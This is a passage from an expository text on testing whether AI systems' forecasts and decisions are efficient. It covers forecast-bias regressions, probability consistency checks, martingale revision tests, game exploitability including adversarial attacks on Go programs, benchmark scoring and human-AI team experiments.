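Here $\varepsilon_i$ is what the line doesn't explain. If the AI's estimates are efficient, $c_0$ and $c_1$ differ from zero only by chance, and so does the coefficient of any other fact she adds. If the AI estimates the hydrogen in stars and $z$ is a star's age, a positive $c_1$ means that its estimates tend to be higher relative to the true amounts for older stars.

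The best-known version of the test uses only the forecast itself. Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed it in 1969, and *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) uses it. The researcher fits $X = \alpha + \beta A + \varepsilon$ and checks whether $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. For the earlier agent that valued £280,000 houses at £260,000 and £320,000 houses at £340,000, the fitted line, in thousands of pounds, is $X = 150 + 0.5A$, so the agent exaggerates the differences between houses. Holden and Peel objected in 1990 that a forecaster can fail this test and still be right on average. Mincer and Zarnowitz's stricter test is the right one for efficiency, because people hear the estimate before they judge it.

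The economist William Nordhaus extended the idea in 1987 to a forecaster's past revisions. If someone who has just raised her inflation forecast usually raises it again the next month, she is taking in the news too slowly, and anyone who notices the pattern can predict her next revision.

Forecasts that cover overlapping periods can be wrong for the same reason. If a bank forecasts inflation a year ahead every month, it may miss the same oil shock in twelve consecutive forecasts, and those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) therefore adjusts its margins of error for correlation across twelve months.

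*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a regression of this kind for older language models that forecast prices in an experimental market. Most of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents made errors that correlated with their forecasts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did best.

A market price is often the most useful fact to try, since it sums up what many people knew. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) looked for the best mixture of an AI system's forecasts and the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. If the AI were efficient relative to people who can see the prices, it would get all the weight. On questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters, the AI got most of the weight, and adding the prices made its forecasts slightly worse on questions left out of the fit. On a harder set of heavily traded markets, the AI got only about a third of the weight, and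 the mixture beat both the AI and the market. So on those markets, neither the AI's forecasts nor the prices were efficient relative to someone who had both.

### How many questions a test needs

In the earlier building projects example, a critic who forecasts 80% for half of the projects and 60% for the rest improves on the AI's Brier score by 0.01. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, language models were improving by about 0.016 a year on the institute's ForecastBench. At that rate, 0.01 is seven or eight months of progress.

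On a single project, luck swamps this advantage:

| Critic's forecast | Her gain if the project is on time | Her gain if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 60% | −0.07 | 0.13 |

Her gains average 0.01, but their standard deviation is 0.089, nearly nine times as large. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and accepts a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't there. She then needs

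$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.0894}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 495$$

independent questions, or about 500. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

This is what she needs to show that her forecasts score better. She needs about 125 questions to show only that the AI's errors lean in the direction she predicted. A better score is harder to show because a correction in the right direction can still be too large to improve the score. The AI's estimates are already inefficient if she can predict the direction of their errors, so the regression is the better test of efficiency.

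| Error in each half | Gain in Brier score | Questions to show the gain | Questions to show the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,050 | 510 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 500 | 125 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 105 | 26 |

These numbers apply to a single rule chosen in advance. Someone who tries 500 rules and divides the 5% equally among them needs about 1,700 questions to have the same chance of confirming a 0.01 gain from any one of them. Fifty questions about the same election also provide far less evidence than fifty independent questions. Many tests are much too small by this standard. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with the best forecasters, mentions a live test on 64 markets, which the researchers who ran it considered too few to distinguish the AI's performance from the market's.

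### Forecasts that contradict each other

People deciding today whether to trust a forecast about 2040 can't check it against the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking an AI's answers for contradictions instead, which people can recognise even if the AI knows far more than they do. They found that a chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, though a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

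If an AI's probabilities contradict each other, some error is certain. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. A critic can't tell which forecast is too high, but she knows that they are 5 percentage points too high on average, whatever the result. The AI is therefore inefficient relative to anyone who adds the two forecasts together.

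Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. They counted a failure only if the contradiction was at least about as bad as the 50% and 60% above. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed often on questions from forecasting websites:

| Check | What must hold | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 58% |
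| Consequence | $P(A) \le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 27% |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 41% |
| Expected evidence | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)P(\text{not } B)$ | 47% |

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, though partly because better models are better at both. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, but this did not reliably make them more accurate or improve their results on other checks. A forecaster can pass the negation check perfectly without being accurate, by giving everything a probability of 50%.

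Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treated the probabilities from 15 models as betting prices and calculated the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probabilities of 14 related events about a share's return the next day. In one case, a model gave 40.0% to a small fall and 38.3% to a small rise, but 81.7% to one or the other. A gambler who bets equal amounts on the first two and against the third makes about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked, whatever the share does.

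Across 100 combinations of share and day, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than GPT-OSS-120B, fell in between. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. They contradicted each other more when a user mentioned that her phone battery was at 70%, and much more when she said that she knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities at once, the contradictions almost vanished. The model could evidently make its forecasts consistent when it produced them together, but people seldom ask for them that way.

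Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used contradictions between a model's forecasts to improve them. For each question, their system generated related ones, such as whether the opposite event would happen, and collected forecasts and reasoning on all of them from GPT-5.1, which could search for news. A small open model, which the researchers had trained on about a year of earlier questions, then revised the forecasts. The revisions improved the Brier score on later ForecastBench questions by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced contradictions by 82–90%.

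The reasoning mattered more than the arithmetic, since the improvement was only 2.7% without it. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%. A standard correction for overconfidence and underconfidence made the score 1.7% worse, so GPT-5.1 had no simple bias of that kind for the researchers to exploit. Its forecasts were still inefficient relative to people equipped with the small model, though an unaided person reading the same reasoning might have found much less to correct.

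### Revisions that people can foresee

An AI that expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. Let $p_t$ be its probability on day $t$. Then, given everything people know that day,

$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{what people know on day } t\,] = p_t$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The forecast may change a lot, but people should not be able to predict the direction. The expected-evidence check above is the same condition applied to news that hasn't arrived yet.

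He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable revisions while language models reasoned about a question. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the first seemed to believe the answer. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

$$p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, p_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

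If the martingale condition holds, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger relative to weak ones. He et al. tested six models with three sets of instructions on three kinds of question: forecasts, debates from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, $\beta_1$ was positive in 51 of these 54 combinations.

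The average $\beta_1$ was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum debates. At 0.037, a belief 30 points stronger than another gains about one point more at each step, so the gap can grow over a long chain of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, no value of $\beta_1$ was clearly different from zero.

One explanation is that the models generate reasons to support their existing beliefs, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. Another is that the first estimate is too close to 50%. A model that starts at 60% when the evidence justifies 80% will also move predictably upwards, but its final estimate will be sound. A third is that the model writes more decisively towards the end, and the judge mistakes this for a change of belief. On forecasting questions, larger violations went with worse Brier scores, which favours the first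 explanation, but some of the models had instructions to defend their initial view. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and did not test how newer models respond to fresh news.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a test that works even when nobody can say which way the revisions lean. For a forecaster who satisfies the martingale condition,

$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\Big] = E\big[\,p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\,\big]$$

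The left side measures how much the forecast moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty is resolved. If a forecast starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled, the squared movements should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecaster who swings between 50% and 60% every day reaches that total in 25 days without getting any nearer to the answer. Exceeding the expected total on one question could be bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds it is overreacting to something.

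### Why random error counts

A language model may give different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each question at least 30 times and split their errors into squared bias and variance, the same two parts as in the house valuer's errors. Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The tasks included science questions and programming, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share seemed to grow with model size, though this trend was noisy.

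"Bias" in this sense need not be predictable. If a model always answers B when the answer is C, an observer who doesn't know the answer can't predict the error. Variance, however, is often a kind of error that efficiency does not permit.

Suppose a user asks an AI for the probability of a strike tomorrow and gets 75%. She asks many more times, and the answers average 60%. If that average is the best available estimate, her first answer was 15 points too high, and she can work this out without knowing anything about strikes. She cannot average out chance in the world in the same way, because she cannot repeat tomorrow.

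Even someone who hears only one answer can sometimes correct it. Suppose house values in a town average £300,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000, and an AI estimates each value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of £10,000. The house values and the errors both follow a bell curve. When the AI estimates £340,000, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because houses that valuable are rare. Houses given that estimate are worth £332,000 on average, so anyone who knows how the town's house values are distributed and how large the AI's random errors are can subtract £8,000.

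Averaging removes most of the random variation between answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues found that combining ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved its Brier score by 6.6%, or about 0.01. If the runs were independent and the researchers simply averaged them, single forecasts must have varied by about ten percentage points from run to run. A single forecast was then inefficient relative to anyone who could run the model nine more times.

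A developer can easily fix this by having the system average its own answers before it replies. Averaging wouldn't help much with the contradictions that Andrews and Sarkar found in GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of that model's answers were identical in all five runs.

### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Some of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these is Cassi AI's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large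 as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no AI had done before.

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, and the human data in the comparison are old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. It also pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April, but that lead had gone by July.

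A further problem with market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so anyone can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at 527 forecasters and found none that clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest to beating it. The two may therefore score about the same on these questions partly because both stay near the market price.

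When the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark for AI forecasters in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead, and it projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal live contest, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, among hundreds of entrants, AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. The winner's developer had worked on it for less than 150 hours. But the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the Cup's forecasts extend only about four months ahead.

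None of these rankings establishes efficiency, because a person with a worse record may still know something the AI has missed. The direct test is to combine human forecasts with the AI's and see whether accuracy improves, though the method of combining them matters. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict which business ventures would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and combining them with the best human expert's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67.

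This doesn't prove that the expert had nothing to add. Suppose an AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a person's 20, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. A simple average of the two has errors of about 12.4, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the person about a tenth of the weight reduces them to 9.8. In general, the person can help if

$$\text{correlation of their errors} < \frac{\text{AI's typical error}}{\text{person's typical error}}$$

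which is 0.5 here. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a weak forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a strong one who duplicates what the group already has. As AI improves, the threshold falls, and people have to be wrong in increasingly different ways to be of any use.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) did fit the weights, and the human prices helped on heavily traded markets but not on ForecastBench. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future, and who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, are too confident in their reasoning, miss connections that others would make, and cannot read some web pages. If he can tell beforehand, and not only in hindsight, which forecasts these faults have made too high, the systems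 are inefficient relative to him.

### Errors the tests would miss

If a system fails one of these tests, it is inefficient relative to anyone who could have used the rule that revealed the error. Passing shows only that nobody detected an error using the rules they tried and the number of questions they had. With 500 questions, a critic who knows of a five-point bias in each half of the forecasts has only about an 80% chance of detecting it, and a much lower chance if she first has to search through hundreds of possible rules.

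Benchmark questions are also a narrow sample, because most must be settled within months for the forecasts to be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts told the blog that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on these. A system could therefore be efficient on benchmark questions but make predictable errors on the questions a government would most like to ask.

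Until a long-range question is resolved, a forecaster's estimates can be checked only for contradictions and foreseeable revisions, and a forecaster can pass both checks while being completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Her probabilities contain no contradictions, and she may never revise them until the market opens.

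Finally, a regression can only include facts that somebody recorded before the outcome. The assistant who knows that the toy shop is always busy in December can predict the AI's error, but if no one asks her until January, the researcher can't tell her knowledge from hindsight.

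## Testing an AI's choices against better alternatives

A choice is harder to score than a forecast. Anyone can check an inflation forecast a year later, when the true figure is public, but people seldom find out what a rejected option would have led to. To show that an agent is instrumentally inefficient, a critic has to produce a better strategy. How easily she can do that depends on how much people know about the best strategy.

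### Where people know perfect play

In a solved game, people know how the game will end if both sides play perfectly. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists checkers, awari and nine men's morris as solved. Nobody has solved chess, but endgame tables give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. A computer builds such a table backwards:

1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
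2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a chess program gives strong moves in any position, but usually without a guarantee that they are perfect, while a table of solved positions gives perfect moves only for the positions it contains. Researchers can therefore use a table to check a program's moves in those positions.

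Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was good enough. They tested a weak and a strong version of its neural network, each on its own and with a small search of 400 simulated continuations per move. Across their three- and four-piece endgames, the mistakes per million positions come to:

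| Version | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 10,500 | 100,000 |
| Weak network with search | 240 | 8,300 |
| Strong network alone | 93 | 2,300 |
| Strong network with search | 0 | 35 |

The 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions amount to about 35 per million. In one position, Leela ranked a drawing move above a winning one until it had simulated about 12,000 continuations.

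Each of these mistakes makes Leela inefficient relative to anyone who has the table. A grandmaster without it may not know which of the 20.6 million positions Leela gets wrong. The table therefore measures how far a program is from optimal, but not whether unaided people could have found the better move.

People could probably improve on a strong program's choices sometimes. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested the networks of two leading chess programs without any search. Based on their counts, in endgames where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network threw away a win in about 0.39% of the positions where White was attacking the pawn, but in only 0.08% of those where the pawn was safe. They note that human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn. Telling the network to consider the capture first might have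 improved its play, though the study does not check whether capturing was the right move each time. Stockfish never plays real games without search, and even a small search removed most of the mistakes in the endgames where the researchers tried it.

In Go, a similar test went worse for the program. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) gave 22 endgame puzzles to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go and split into small separate battles, so an exact solver can find the best move. White can win every puzzle by half a point. With its strong network and a small search, KataGo found a winning move in 73.6% of them. Longer searches improved the results at first and then made them worse. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search but a losing move after a longer search. A person who knows the mathematics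 can solve puzzles that KataGo gets wrong, so KataGo is inefficient relative to that person, at least in this unusual kind of endgame.

Husna and Müller also describe a comparison between the two top programs for awari, a game of sowing seeds into pits, and the solved game. The programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, though people had assumed they were almost perfect. Experts had judged how much the programs could still improve by how well they played against everybody else, but those results didn't reveal the gap.

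Language models can do much worse than specialised programs. Rada and Lisý (2026) found in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played the matchstick game Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. In Connect Four, each of the three lost all ten of its games against a moderately strong search program. They each lasted about ten moves on average, although perfect play lasts until move 41. Ten games is a small sample, and newer models may do better, but these three were clearly inefficient relative to anyone who could run the search program.

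### Exploitability

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses exact solvers to grade programs at Connect Four and at Hex on a 7-by-7 board. No practical solver exists for Go on a 9-by-9 board, so the study uses matches against other programs, which give no absolute measure of how well a program plays. Another approach is to look for the opponent that does best against the agent.

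The usual measure applies to games for two players in which one wins what the other loses. In an equilibrium of such a game, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Let $v$ be what the opponent earns on average in equilibrium, and $b(\sigma)$ the most that any opponent can earn against the strategy $\sigma$. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability as the difference:

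$$\epsilon(\sigma) = b(\sigma) - v$$

A simple poker game illustrates this. Two players each put one chip into the pot. Ann then gets a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can bet one more chip or show her hand. If she bets, Bob can call by adding a chip, or fold, which gives her the pot. Ann always bets with a winning hand, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one. In equilibrium, she bluffs with a third of her losing hands, Bob calls two-thirds of her bets, and Ann wins an average of a third of a chip per deal.

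| How often Ann bluffs | Her average against equilibrium Bob | Her average against Bob's best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.33 | 0 (Bob always folds) | 0.33 |
| One time in three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always | 0.33 | 0 (Bob always calls) | 0.33 |

All three policies earn the same against an equilibrium opponent. Ann could play a million deals against an equilibrium Bob without learning that never bluffing is a weakness, because he doesn't exploit it.

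In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in language models. They generated new betting games, so that no model could have memorised the solutions, and worked out exact equilibria for 27 of them. Against the equilibrium, the five leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra made no costly error in 99.1% of its decisions. But the models seldom randomised, and the best of them nearly always made the same choice in the same situation. An opponent playing the best reply could win about 0.06 chips a deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest. The calculation assumes that the models otherwise played the equilibrium, so their full exploitability may be higher. The researchers also could not solve the largest games, where the models differed most.

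A strategy that nobody can exploit may still be inefficient. If Bob folds every time, Ann's equilibrium strategy earns her a third of a chip, but always bluffing would earn her a whole chip. Anyone who noticed Bob's habit could suggest this change. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains poker agents to exploit weak opponents and checks that they still come close to breaking even against an equilibrium player.

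The critic's knowledge of the opponent also matters here. In another of Shadarevian and colleagues' experiments, models played against fixed programs. Replies were scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it could not see the program's strategy and about 1 when it could. Someone who had read the program could therefore have given it useful advice in the first case, but someone who had seen only what GPT-5.4 saw might not have.

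In large games, no computer can calculate the best reply exactly. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), poker researchers use a simplified reply, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the simplified reply wins half a chip a hand, the best reply would win at least that much. Researchers can also train a second agent to beat the first. A flaw that this agent finds after a day of training is worse than one that takes it a year. If the second agent fails, the first may still have flaws that this kind of training doesn't find.

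### The Go programs that lost to weak players

By 2022, programs such as KataGo had been far ahead of human professionals for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering it into positions where it made serious blunders. They did not play Go well in general. Human amateurs lose to KataGo but, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, easily beat the trained opponents.

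Human experts could also learn the method and use it against KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help. So once the results were out, KataGo was not efficient at Go relative to a strong player who had read about them, however many games it won against everyone else. Whether it had been efficient relative to people a year earlier depends on which strategies count as available to them then. Nobody had thought of this one, but people with enough computing power and a reason to look could have found it.

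Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They trained the program on positions constructed to show the weakness, trained it over several rounds against newer attackers, and switched to a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the original attack, so people could roughly predict the kind of mistake the defended programs would make, though not the exact moves.

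It is unclear whether any Go program from 2025 or 2026 would do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still uses KataGo's defeat to show how vulnerable trained agents are, and adds a faster way to search for such weaknesses. Until a program has withstood newly trained opponents, its record against normal opponents is not enough to show that it is efficient at Go.

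### The best known human answer

For most problems in mathematics, an AI's answer can be compared with the best known result, since there is no table of optimal answers or opponent to test it against. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to write programs, scores what the programs produce, and keeps improving the better ones. It can work on any problem for which a computer can score an answer.

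One of AlphaEvolve's tests was matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications of numbers to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives $7^2 = 49$ for 4-by-4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. It fell short for the other two. On more than 50 open problems from other areas of mathematics, it matched the best known result in about 75% and beat it in about 20%.

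*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on it for several.

Where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best published answer, it was inefficient relative to people who could look that answer up, because they could have suggested something better. A match is harder to interpret, because the published answer may or may not be the best possible. For 2-by-2 matrices, mathematicians have proved that seven multiplications are the minimum, so no method can use fewer than Strassen's. On a problem without such a proof, AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians may both have stopped well short of the best answer.

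When AlphaEvolve beats a record, it shows that the best human answer was not optimal, but people might still be able to beat AlphaEvolve's answer. Records vary in how many people have tried to break them, from hundreds to hardly any. A fairer comparison would give mathematicians AlphaEvolve's answer, a computer and a few months, and count how often they beat it.

AI systems have since solved problems well beyond this kind. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions an open problem about paths through a network that Donald Knuth resolved with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in a single batch, many of them in a formal language that a computer can check. But these examples are all successes, and without knowing how many problems the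 systems attempted, nobody can calculate a miss rate like the two in 54.

### Scoring against human play

New tasks may have no record either, in which case researchers have to measure human performance themselves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games on a 64-by-64 grid that come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep private for testing.

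The score depends on the number of actions. If people playing for the first time typically need $h$ actions to finish a level (the upper median among those who finish it) and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%. In the example that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives, one that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out, the second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose an AI plays a game of five levels. It finishes three at the human pace and the fourth with twice as many actions, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

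$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

A score of 100% would not establish that an AI is efficient, because the standard is a typical beginner. If people typically need ten actions for a level and the best player needs six, an AI that takes ten gets full marks even though that player has a better solution. Thinking time does not affect the score, so an AI could compute for an hour before each move without losing points.

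In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. If Astra finished every level at the same pace relative to people, 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than they need. It could also mean that Astra matched human speed on most levels and failed the rest.

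Whether Astra plays these games as well as a typical person therefore depends on what counts as the agent. The model in the Standard harness was inefficient relative to OpenAI's engineers, who knew a better way to run it. If the agent includes their software, it already has that improvement, and a critic would have to find another one to show that the agent is inefficient.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives a more extreme case. GPT-5.6 Sol played chess against Stockfish set to level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20. In one game it chose each move itself, soon gave away a pawn and lost. In a later game it let a chess engine it had written choose every move, and won. Someone who knew no chess could have improved its play in the first game by suggesting that it write a program to choose its moves.

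The computing budget is also part of the agent being tested. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates ARC-AGI-3 entries that run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours from those that use the largest commercial models without any limit. A low score on one processor is not evidence of how the same method would perform on a thousand.

### The test by addition

OpenAI's engineers improved Astra's score by adding something to it, and the same idea gives a general test. If an AI is efficient relative to a group of people, their advice cannot improve its results on average. For every way of combining its judgement with theirs that they can think of,

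$$E[U \mid \text{AI with their advice}] \le E[U \mid \text{AI alone}]$$

The test requires only a way to score the results, so it works without a table of perfect play or a record to beat. It covers only advice, because physical help, such as carrying a robot upstairs, doesn't show that the robot chose badly.

The "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence applies this test to a large group of people, requiring the system to do virtually as well without them as with them. Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for not adopting it. First, it sets a higher bar than their main definition, possibly much higher if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superintelligent range. Second, it encourages readers to overlook that someone still has to direct such a system towards results people find worthwhile. The second reason matters less for efficiency, which takes the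 agent's goal as given.

Chess has the longest history of human-computer teams. Garry Kasparov introduced matches between players assisted by computers in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an open online tournament that grandmasters also entered. Human help clearly still improved play then. Teams had begun to lose to programs playing alone by around 2016, though that date, from *Relative ability*, is uncertain.

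The chess programs of that earlier period could still be improved a great deal. *PAWN* (2026) cites estimated ratings of 2747 for the first version of Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18, a difference at which the first version would be expected to win none of 100 games. A program can still have plenty of room to improve after people can no longer point out better moves. The later gains came from new methods and neural networks, not from grandmasters' corrections.

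It is slightly odd for a team of a human and a program to lose to the same program playing alone, because the human could always have accepted every move the program suggested. Her interventions must have done more harm than good, so the result is as much evidence about her judgement as about the program.

### Teams in experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same thing in many other tasks. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than the human alone when the human was stronger, and that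 the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents doing nearly all the searching, reading and calculation. They measured each difference in standard deviations of the scores:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
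| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of them include a test of the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

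These averages don't quite measure the AI's efficiency. If the human is better than the AI, a team can beat the AI but still do worse than the human alone. The experiment then appears in the table as a loss, even though the AI is inefficient.

Choosing the better of two measured scores also sets the standard slightly too high. Suppose a human and an AI would both average 70 points in the long run, and each measured average has a random error of about 3 points. The higher of the two will average about 71.7, so a team that also averages 70 will seem about 1.7 points worse. This bias cannot explain large losses where the AI is far ahead, but it could account for some of the small ones.

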